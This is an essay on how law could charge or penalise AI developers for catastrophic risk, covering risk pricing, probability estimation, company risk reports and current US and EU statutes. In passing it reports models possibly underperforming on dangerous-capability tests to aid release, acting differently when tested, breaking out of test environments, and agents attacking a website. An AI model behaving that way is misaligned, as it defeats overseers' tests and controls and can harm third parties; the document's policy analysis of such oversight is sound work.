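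Five developers worth $500 billion each could together pay up to $2.5 trillion. That would cover a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, but not one on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which Friedman says may have cost the United States $16 trillion.

The scheme doesn't directly change what a reckless company stands to lose, which for Dogwood is at most $500 billion. Friedman would normally make Dogwood spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything, which avoids weakening Dogwood's incentive to be careful. Any improvement has to come from the rivals, who know more about AI than any regulator and could agree on safety practices and outside audits. But Dogwood might refuse to let competitors inspect its most valuable secrets, and the companies might use their agreements to keep newcomers out. The scheme is also rather unfair to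 a careful company that did everything it could to restrain Dogwood and then has to pay for Dogwood's disaster.

### Whether paying makes it permissible

Suppose the housemate who played Russian roulette on a sleeping woman had first left a cheque by her bed for about $1.7 million, the value of a one-in-six chance of death at $10 million per life. She might have accepted the offer if he had asked, but he didn't, and he would still belong in prison. Charging AI developers for risk could seem equally wrong, because it lets them pay to endanger people who never agreed to it.

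In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden and a price as money paid for doing what is permitted, according to *Regulation* magazine's summary of the article (*The Carrot and the Stick*, 1985). A price usually depends on the harm, regardless of anyone's state of mind. A sanction often depends on whether the offender acted intentionally, and even a slight violation brings the full penalty. By these definitions, apocalypse insurance and a tax on expected harm are prices, while an extinction bounty is a sanction.

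Cooter thought officials should use a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but can't easily measure the harm, and a price when the reverse is true. By that rule, a sanction suits Birch's test. Birch's engineers knew that a computer worm belongs in a sealed enclosure, but nobody could say with much confidence how much damage an escape would do.

Mistakes in setting the amount also matter less with a sanction than with a price. Most sanctions are more than large enough to deter, so people respond mainly to which conduct is forbidden rather than to the amount, as they would with a price. If a regulator underestimates a risk tenfold, a company can take that risk for a tenth of the proper price, but a fine for using a leaky enclosure may still deter even if it is far too small by Hanson's formula.

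This objection doesn't rule out prices altogether. Governments let people drive, fly and run factories even though some bystanders will die, and charging people for the danger they create is better than not charging them. A law could forbid Birch's test and still charge developers for the risk that remains when they follow the rules. The objection is strongest when the remaining risk is one of extinction, because a company that pays the full price has still decided for everyone else that the risk is worth taking.

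### Whether the charge should count the benefits

A charge for risk could discourage useful projects, as van der Merwe and colleagues feared strict liability would. Hanson similarly thinks excessive liability in product safety can make companies too cautious.

Suppose a company called Fir has a medical research model that would bring $30 billion in benefits, of which Fir would earn $6 billion and patients would get the rest. The model's expected harm is $20 billion. Deploying it would leave society $10 billion better off, but if Fir had to pay a $20 billion charge, it would lose $14 billion, so it won't deploy the model.

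Trout uses such public benefits to justify capping liability so that premiums stay affordable. If a cap reduced Fir's charge to $5 billion, Fir would deploy its model, but so would a company with an equally dangerous model that earned $6 billion and did nothing for anyone else. A subsidy like the one Weil suggests would work better. If the government paid Fir $24 billion for the benefits to patients and still charged it $20 billion for the risk, Fir would come out $10 billion ahead, which equals society's net gain. The other company would get no subsidy and would not deploy its model. Fir would also keep its full incentive to make its model safer.

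But somebody has to measure the benefits, and Fir has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Credits for reducing extinction risk could be absurdly large. If a developer persuaded the government that its model lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, perhaps by helping to prevent a pandemic, it could claim a credit of $82 billion. Most frontier developers could make a similar case. Soares suggests limiting such claims by counting only the benefits that the world would not otherwise get. If a safer company would have produced the same medicines two years later, Fir should get credit only for those two years.

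## Proving how much risk was created and by whom

The calculations for Fir and Dogwood took the chance of a disaster as given. A real court or regulator would have to estimate it, and billions of dollars of the company's money would depend on the estimate.

### Whose probability counts

Suppose Birch's managers honestly thought their worm test had a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a catastrophe. A sensible expert with the same information would have said 1 in 500, and a regulator had published a figure of 1 in 100 for tests of that kind. Setting a fine requires choosing one of these figures, which Lewis's lottery does not. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 million, $2 billion or $10 billion, respectively.

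The managers' own estimate matters to whether they deserve punishment, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk. But it is a poor basis for setting a charge, because the most overconfident company would then pay the least. One advantage of the regulator's figure is that Birch could have looked it up before running the test. However, a single figure for a whole class of tests will be wrong for many of them, and Birch knows its own enclosure better than any official does. A regulator could therefore charge less to a company that produces good evidence that its risk is lower.

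Weil's formula for lawsuits uses the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated without hindsight. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let jurors choose from the range of estimates a reasonable person could have reached. If Birch's range ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the jury could pick anything from $1 billion to $10 billion.

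Weil's rule also spares jurors the confusing question of how the incident that led to the lawsuit affects the risk of catastrophe. The incident makes it more likely that the system was badly misaligned, but it makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the company will probably withdraw it.

### When the thing to prove is a probability

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. Here the claim is about the size of the risk, so the plaintiff can meet this standard even if a catastrophe was unlikely. For example, someone who has inspected the revolver can be certain beyond reasonable doubt that one round of Russian roulette carries a one-in-six chance of death.

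Courts already handle claims like this in medicine. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Washington's supreme court let the case go to a jury even though he would probably have died anyway. Many courts now award a share of the damages that reflects the lost chance. Doctors can estimate that chance from the survival rates of thousands of similar patients, but AI experts' estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of a thousand.

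Suppose a developer's test could have caused $1 trillion of harm. Some well-qualified experts put the chance at 0.01%, others at 10%, and nobody thinks it was below 0.01%. The expected harm is then either $100 million or $100 billion. The table shows what the developer would owe under different rules, depending on which experts the jurors find more convincing.

| Rule for choosing the probability | Jurors 60% confident in the low figure | Jurors 60% confident in the high figure |
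|---|---|---|
| Highest figure they accept beyond reasonable doubt | $100 million | $100 million |
| Highest figure they think more likely than not | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Weighted geometric average | $1.6 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Weighted ordinary average | $40 billion | $60 billion |

Under the more-likely-than-not rule, a modest change in the jurors' confidence raises the bill a thousandfold. The rule can also deter very badly. Suppose the low figure is right in 60 of 100 such cases and the high figure in the other 40. The expected harm is about $4 trillion, but if every jury finds the low figure more likely, the developers will pay only $10 billion in total. They would pay the full $4 trillion if charged the ordinary average, and about $160 billion if charged the geometric average, which forecasters often use when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

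So the ordinary average seems right for a charge that is only a price. It gives each side a reason to hire the most extreme expert it can find, which is a good reason for the court to appoint its own. But it would be a bad basis for a criminal conviction, because 60 of the 100 developers would be paying 400 times the expected harm they caused. A criminal statute could avoid the dispute by prohibiting the taking of any unauthorised risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 or more, since both groups of experts would agree that this developer had taken such a risk.

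The disagreement matters even less if the catastrophe is extinction, because no company could pay for even the optimists' 0.01%.

### Surveys of experts

A court might turn to a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. In one such study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

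The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carry on as usual. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts thought practical and affordable precautions would bring both down to 12%, but that none of the 24 would fall below 5%.

These figures are alarming but would be of little use to a prosecutor. Hurricane Katrina would have counted as a catastrophe on the financial scale. The panel members were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, which is what a court would most need to know. Estimates for 2030 in earlier forecasting tournaments ranged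 from 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths.

The survey also covers all the world's AI over five years. If five developers contributed equally and independently to the 21.5%, each would be responsible for about 4.7%. But nobody knows whether they do, and a careful developer would rightly object to paying as much as a careless one. The survey might help more in judging whether precautions are worthwhile, since the experts thought precautions would nearly halve some of the largest risks, though they may have had different precautions in mind.

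### Tests of the model itself

Weil suggests estimating the risk from one system by examining each way it could cause a catastrophe. For each way, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe like that, and another would estimate the chance that it would do so if it could.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being able to disable a national power grid, and a 1% chance of trying if it is able to. The chance of disaster by this path is 0.05%, so if the disaster would do $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $500 million. A second path, through a weapon that someone builds with the model's help, might add $1 billion. Weil treats the total, here $1.5 billion, as a lower bound, because the testers won't have thought of everything. But the total is a lower bound only if they haven't exaggerated the risks they did think of.

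Estimating what a model would do is the harder part. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent, realistic tests, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives testers 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about once in 3,300 attempts. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without misbehavior.

Models may also notice that they are in a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, surprisingly, some models that often thought about how testers would judge them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A court could therefore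 trust tests more to show which of two models is safer than to estimate the probability that either will misbehave.

### Company risk reports

Companies have begun to publish their own assessments, which mostly describe risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, calls some dangers "very unlikely" and others "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. A jury can't calculate expected harm from a word like "low". For a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion if "low" means 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if it means 1 in 100,000.

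The reports are better evidence of what a company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. In October, the company told investors in a securities filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies have some reason to be candid in such filings because investors can sue over misleading ones.

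An outside review can help a court decide how far to trust a company's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic's August rating of low risk was right. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training.

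The reviewers found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither.

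In a trial, Anthropic's lawyers could quote the conclusion, while the other side could quote the reasons. The reasons seem more important for future cases, because a model's safety is little evidence about the next model if it comes only from a lack of ability. METR made similar criticisms of the earlier February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where it questioned Anthropic's use of a survey because people's answers to such surveys are often poorly calibrated.

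A court would have better evidence if the same outsiders examined every company, because jurors could at least ask whether the defendant was more dangerous than its competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The case against using numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that nobody should base policy on these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact using physics. Neither method works for human extinction by AI, which has never happened and which no established theory predicts. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much either, because it takes an enormous number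 of forecasts to tell whether someone who says 1% is more accurate about rare events than someone who says 0.01%.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is large or small. This is a strong objection to fining a company exactly $2 billion because a witness put the risk at 0.2%. It is a weaker objection to risk-triggered sanctions in general, since a law against testing worms in leaky enclosures needs no exact figure. Legislators would still have to judge that the danger justifies the rule, even if they never put a number on it. Nuclear insurers, who had very few accidents to learn from, also did better than this argument might lead us to expect.

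### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Expected harm has a further problem when the possible harm is vast. Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, if it stays habitable for a billion years. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing all those lives has an expected cost of

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ × $10,000,000 = $100 billion.

A witness who persuaded a jury that a new spreadsheet program carried a tiny chance of catastrophe could bankrupt almost any company that sold it. If the jury found the chance even smaller, the witness could offset that by claiming that more future lives were at stake.

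Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above a modest benefit that is certain. Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving a million. You would surely take the gamble, and then perhaps another that was slightly riskier and saved vastly more. If you keep accepting such trades, you end up with almost no chance of saving anyone, but it is hard to say which trade you should have refused.

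The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000. This would excuse far too much, since a 1-in-20,000 chance of extinction amounts to 410,000 expected deaths. A company could also divide a dangerous project into 1,000 steps, each with a 1-in-20,000 risk, and ignore a total risk of nearly 5%. A court could prevent that by adding up the risks of all the steps, but it would still need a good reason to ignore 410,000 expected deaths.

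Capping the harm by counting only people alive now works better. The harm could then be at most $82 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-trillion risk would cost the spreadsheet company $82,000. The cap leaves out future generations, who may matter a great deal morally. But it makes little practical difference for the risks people seriously worry about, because the charges for those are already more than any company can pay. A judge should also exclude any probability that the witness can't support with evidence, however small it is.

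### Measuring something easier

A law can avoid estimating the risk of each system by penalising something that usually accompanies risk. The simplest proxy is the amount of computation used to train a model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can also designate equally capable models trained with less computation.

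Companies can calculate how much computation training a model will take before they start, and the figure is hard to dispute afterwards. But computation is a crude guide to danger. A huge model that only predicts the weather may be harmless. And if better methods halve the computation a given ability needs each year, then three years after a model is trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, an equally dangerous successor will need only 5 × 10²⁴ and will fall below a threshold of 10²⁵.

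Thresholds based on what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but companies usually set them and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

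Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. In one test of biological skill, graders thought experts would have needed 15 working days to do without the new model what they did with it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the new model hadn't reached the next biology threshold, but Mowshowitz asks what number would have changed that decision. If companies were fined for crossing a threshold, they would have a reason to keep the threshold vague.

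Another option is to penalise a company for breaking its own safety plan. A court could often decide whether it had done so by comparing what the company promised with what it did, without estimating any probability. However, the company can rewrite its plan. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the third version of Anthropic's plan as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also relays a critic's charge that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker compliance document alongside it. Dario Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

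He has a point, since a company that can't change its plan will be stuck with its mistakes. But if companies are punished only for breaking promises, the company that promises least is the safest. The law would have to set a minimum for what a plan contains. Obeying the plan also shouldn't be a complete defence. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, an American court found a tugboat company at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost very little compared with the cargo that sank.

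### Sanctions that teach companies not to look

A company can most easily avoid evidence of risk by not collecting any. According to research that Kierans and colleagues describe, Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. In AI, much of the public evidence comes from companies that looked for it. Anthropic found the last of its four break-ins while gathering transcripts for METR, after its first search had missed it. A company that expected a billion-dollar fine might not have offered METR the transcripts.

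The usual solution is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report a problem. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension from the aviation regulator, unless the violation caused an accident. A similar rule could protect Birch if it reported that its worm had escaped. The rule shouldn't protect Birch from punishment for knowingly using a leaky enclosure, if prosecutors can prove that from other evidence. It also shouldn't reduce the compensation Birch owes to anyone it hurt.

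A safe harbour does nothing about companies that never test, so failing to test has to be expensive too. Suppose a company thinks proper tests have a 20% chance of revealing a 5% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and an 80% chance of revealing a 0.1% risk. If the regulator assumes a 0.1% risk for untested models, the company owes $1 billion if it doesn't test and $10.8 billion on average if it does. If the regulator assumes 5%, the company owes $50 billion if it doesn't test, so testing saves it $39.2 billion on average. Outsiders would have to run or check the tests, since a company with that much at stake might design easy ones.

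Good records can also help an honest company. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that a nuclear operator could reduce its liability by documenting how it managed risks. An AI company that expects the same treatment has less reason to avoid putting its engineers' worries in writing.

### Rivals who would build it anyway

Once a court has an estimate of the risk, it has to decide who created that risk. A developer may argue that it added none, because a rival would have built the same system. Amodei makes a more careful version of this argument. He thinks Anthropic can raise industry standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company stays at the frontier.

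The law doesn't usually excuse someone because another person would have done the same harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial cause, even if the other fire would have done the damage anyway. Without such a rule, five developers who each imposed a 1% risk could all blame each other, and nobody would be held responsible for the combined risk of nearly 5%.

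If every developer pays for its own risk, the excuse that a rival would have gone ahead anyway also becomes less plausible, because the rival might decide that the project isn't worth the charge. This reasoning doesn't apply to rivals in countries without such a charge. A company that actually displaced a more dangerous one may deserve credit for the difference in risk, but it should have to prove it, just as Fir has to prove what its medicines add.

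### Operators and open weights

Suppose a bank buys an agent that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. To save time, the bank turns off human approval of the agent's actions, which raises the chance to 1 in 1,000. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $1 billion. The natural division is to charge the developer $10 million and the bank the other $990 million.

But if the developer knew that half its customers switched off the approval step, it should also be held responsible for some of the increase in risk. Kierans and colleagues note that American nuclear operators can be liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' own security was inadequate. Charging both companies the full $990 million would give each a strong reason to keep the safeguard, but together they would pay almost twice the expected harm and might abandon a useful product. This overcharging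 is a bigger problem if the charge is meant as a price for the risk than if it is meant as a penalty, since courts don't halve each person's sentence when two people commit a crime together.

It isn't always obvious who could have prevented the danger. In Anthropic's four break-ins, an outside partner built the test environments and was best placed to check that they were offline. Anthropic supplied the models and could have watched them more closely. The experts in the Delphi study generally assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators, and much less to users and the public. But Saeri and colleagues observe that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so a survey can't settle them.

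A developer has less of an excuse when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, train away its safeguards and run it where the developer can't see or stop it. Whoever does this may be anonymous or unable to pay damages. So the developer should pay for the expected harm from altered versions it could have foreseen, and should test a version without safeguards before release. The developer could fairly ask the court to subtract the risk from equally capable models that anyone could already download. This differs from arguing that a rival would build the model anyway, because these other models already exist and the court can examine them.

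### The executive who signs off

If a company's shareholders bear the whole penalty, the executive who approved the risk may lose little. American law sometimes makes executives personally guilty through the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant, John Park, was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted.

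The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food law. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so, but not that he intended it or took part in it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. He was fined $250, but two egg company executives whose products had spread salmonella later got three months in jail under the same doctrine.

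One advantage of applying the doctrine to AI companies is that it can cover an executive who didn't believe the warnings. The person responsible may also be easy to identify. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's plan gives its chief executive, among others, a chance to veto big advances in capability. If other companies responded by leaving approval to a committee, a statute could require them to name one officer who has to sign off.

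However, Park was guilty because Acme had broken a specific law about food. A prosecutor couldn't use the doctrine against the head of Birch just for running a risky company. Birch would first have to have broken a law, such as a ban on testing worms outside an approved enclosure. Even then, jail seems too harsh for an executive who had no reason to suspect the violation. A fine or a ban from running such tests would be fairer, with prison only for those who knew about the leak and signed anyway.

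## What AI laws and bills penalise now

Among American laws, the frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois come closest to covering a test like Birch's. Each defines catastrophic risk, but a company can create such a risk without breaking any of them. They fine companies for failing to publish documents, report incidents, tell the truth or follow their own safety plans.

### California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

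California's law, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its definition of catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model could "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". A risk of more than $1 billion in property damage also counts. All the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

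- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Birch's worm test probably created a catastrophic risk in this sense, if a court accepts that a 1-in-500 chance is "material". But California doesn't fine companies for creating such a risk. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own "frontier AI framework".

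The framework is a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using models internally. The company must describe its approach to each subject and follow it, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. So if Birch's framework promised to test self-copying software only in a sealed enclosure, the state could fine Birch up to $1 million for breaking that promise. If the framework promised only "appropriate containment", Birch could dispute whether it had broken the promise, and if the framework didn't mention containment, Birch might not owe a fine.

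Birch probably wouldn't have to report the escape either. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Birch's engineers asked for the worm, so their model didn't deceive them. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents physically injured nobody, so whether it was reportable would depend mainly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The law is meant to give officials early warnings, but it doesn't require developers to report some of the most useful near misses.

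The ban on false statements comes closest to penalising risk, because it covers materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a company's models. If a company privately put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and told the public it was negligible, the state could fine it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honestly overconfident company would therefore have to show that its confidence was reasonable, which it would not have to do to defend itself against a charge of recklessness.

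New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four triggers as California's law and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

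Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. National Law Review reports that the maximum fines are the same as New York's and that companies can also be fined for not having an independent audit each year. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the company complied with the rules and to assess its internal controls, so an audit could find that a company had fully followed a plan that was itself inadequate.

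New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate there without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. A company that files it and pays its share of the scheme's running costs can keep operating, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the fines for the main violations, however powerful their models are. A start-up that has spent billions on training and sold nothing would have to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but these laws set no fine for lying about it. PYMNTS describes a proposed amendment, RAISE Act 2.0, that would close this gap in New York by covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would also require a senior officer to certify the company's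 filings.

Enforcement in New York and Illinois has not begun. New York has opened a registration website, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### Two bans that did not become law

Legislators in both California and New York first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Its penalties went up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million, then $300 million. The final text allowed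 these penalties if a violation harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The second condition would have made them risk-triggered sanctions, though for a narrow set of risks. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in dangerous settings.

The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, had a similar ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes that an AI commits with limited human intervention. Fines could reach $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul signed this version in December 2025 only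 after lawmakers agreed to change it. The replacement has no such ban, and its fines are a tenth as large. The committee analysis *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) records that SB 53's maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million while California's legislature was considering the bill.

The bans would have covered a case that the present laws miss. Suppose a company publishes a framework that allows it to release any model with less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. It truthfully reports that its new model has a 5% chance, then releases it. The company owes no fine under SB 53, because it published its framework, followed it and reported the risk truthfully. A ban on unreasonable risk would almost certainly have prohibited the release.

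Such a ban is open to the same objection about fair warning that critics make to endangerment crimes, because a company can't tell in advance from the word "unreasonable" how much risk is too much. It is also unclear whether either ban would have applied to Birch. New York's covered deployment, and California's exempted reasonable evaluation of a model, so Birch could have argued that it was only running a test.

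### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any of the American state laws to penalising risk itself. It imposes extra duties on companies that sell general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, these companies must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The company with the 5% risk could therefore break European law by doing too little about the danger, even if it was honest about it.

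Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a company reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because negligence is enough, a company can be fined even if it sincerely believed that its model was safe.

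The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models started to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could fine these providers from 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that Birch had only tested internally.

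### The fines compared with revenue

The table compares the largest penalties with the revenue of a company that takes in $30 billion a year, or about $1 million every 18 minutes. It includes the fines of up to $1 million a day in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, as reported in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Law or bill | Largest penalty | Share of $30 billion |
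|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.003% |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended; Illinois, SB 315 | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.01% |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | $30 million per repeat violation | 0.1% |
| New York, proposed RAISE Act 2.0 | $90 million for a repeat violation lasting 30 days | 0.3% |
| Great American AI Act draft | $365 million for a violation lasting a year | 1.2% |
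| European Union, AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3% |

A small fine can still deter violations when obeying the law is cheap. Writing an honest report costs a company far less than $1 million, and a public finding that it had lied about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine. States can also fine a company for more than one violation.

Small fines give a company much less reason to keep an expensive promise. Suppose Dogwood's framework commits it to its $4 billion safeguard. If Dogwood skips the safeguard and California finds one violation, Dogwood pays at most $1 million and saves nearly $4 billion. It could even avoid the fine by removing the commitment first, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

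RAISE Act 2.0 would improve on this by charging up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Even at the higher rate, Dogwood's fines would take more than three and a half years to reach $4 billion. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that developers could treat fines of $1 million a day as a cost of doing business. It suggests a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. For the company in the table, that would be $30 million a day, or more than a third of its annual revenue if the violation lasted a year. This would give Dogwood a good reason to keep its promise, but an even stronger reason not to make one.

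### Proposals and orders in Washington

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns part of the Great American AI Act into a separate bill. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This is much the same approach as the states take, but the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among those laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay. If Congress passed the bill, New York might lose the power to impose its daily fines soon after gaining it.

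The same essay criticises the bill for dropping the earlier draft's strong protections for whistleblowers. This omission is serious because the bill depends on companies telling the truth, and often only an employee can show that a published risk assessment differs from the private one. Illinois protects employees responsible for critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

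Unlike the state laws, the earlier draft would also have had auditors judge twice a year whether a company followed its safety plan and whether the plan was adequate. Judging adequacy would have made it harder for a company to protect itself by promising very little.

Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would go further, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still negotiating how much power the government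 would get and who would test the models.

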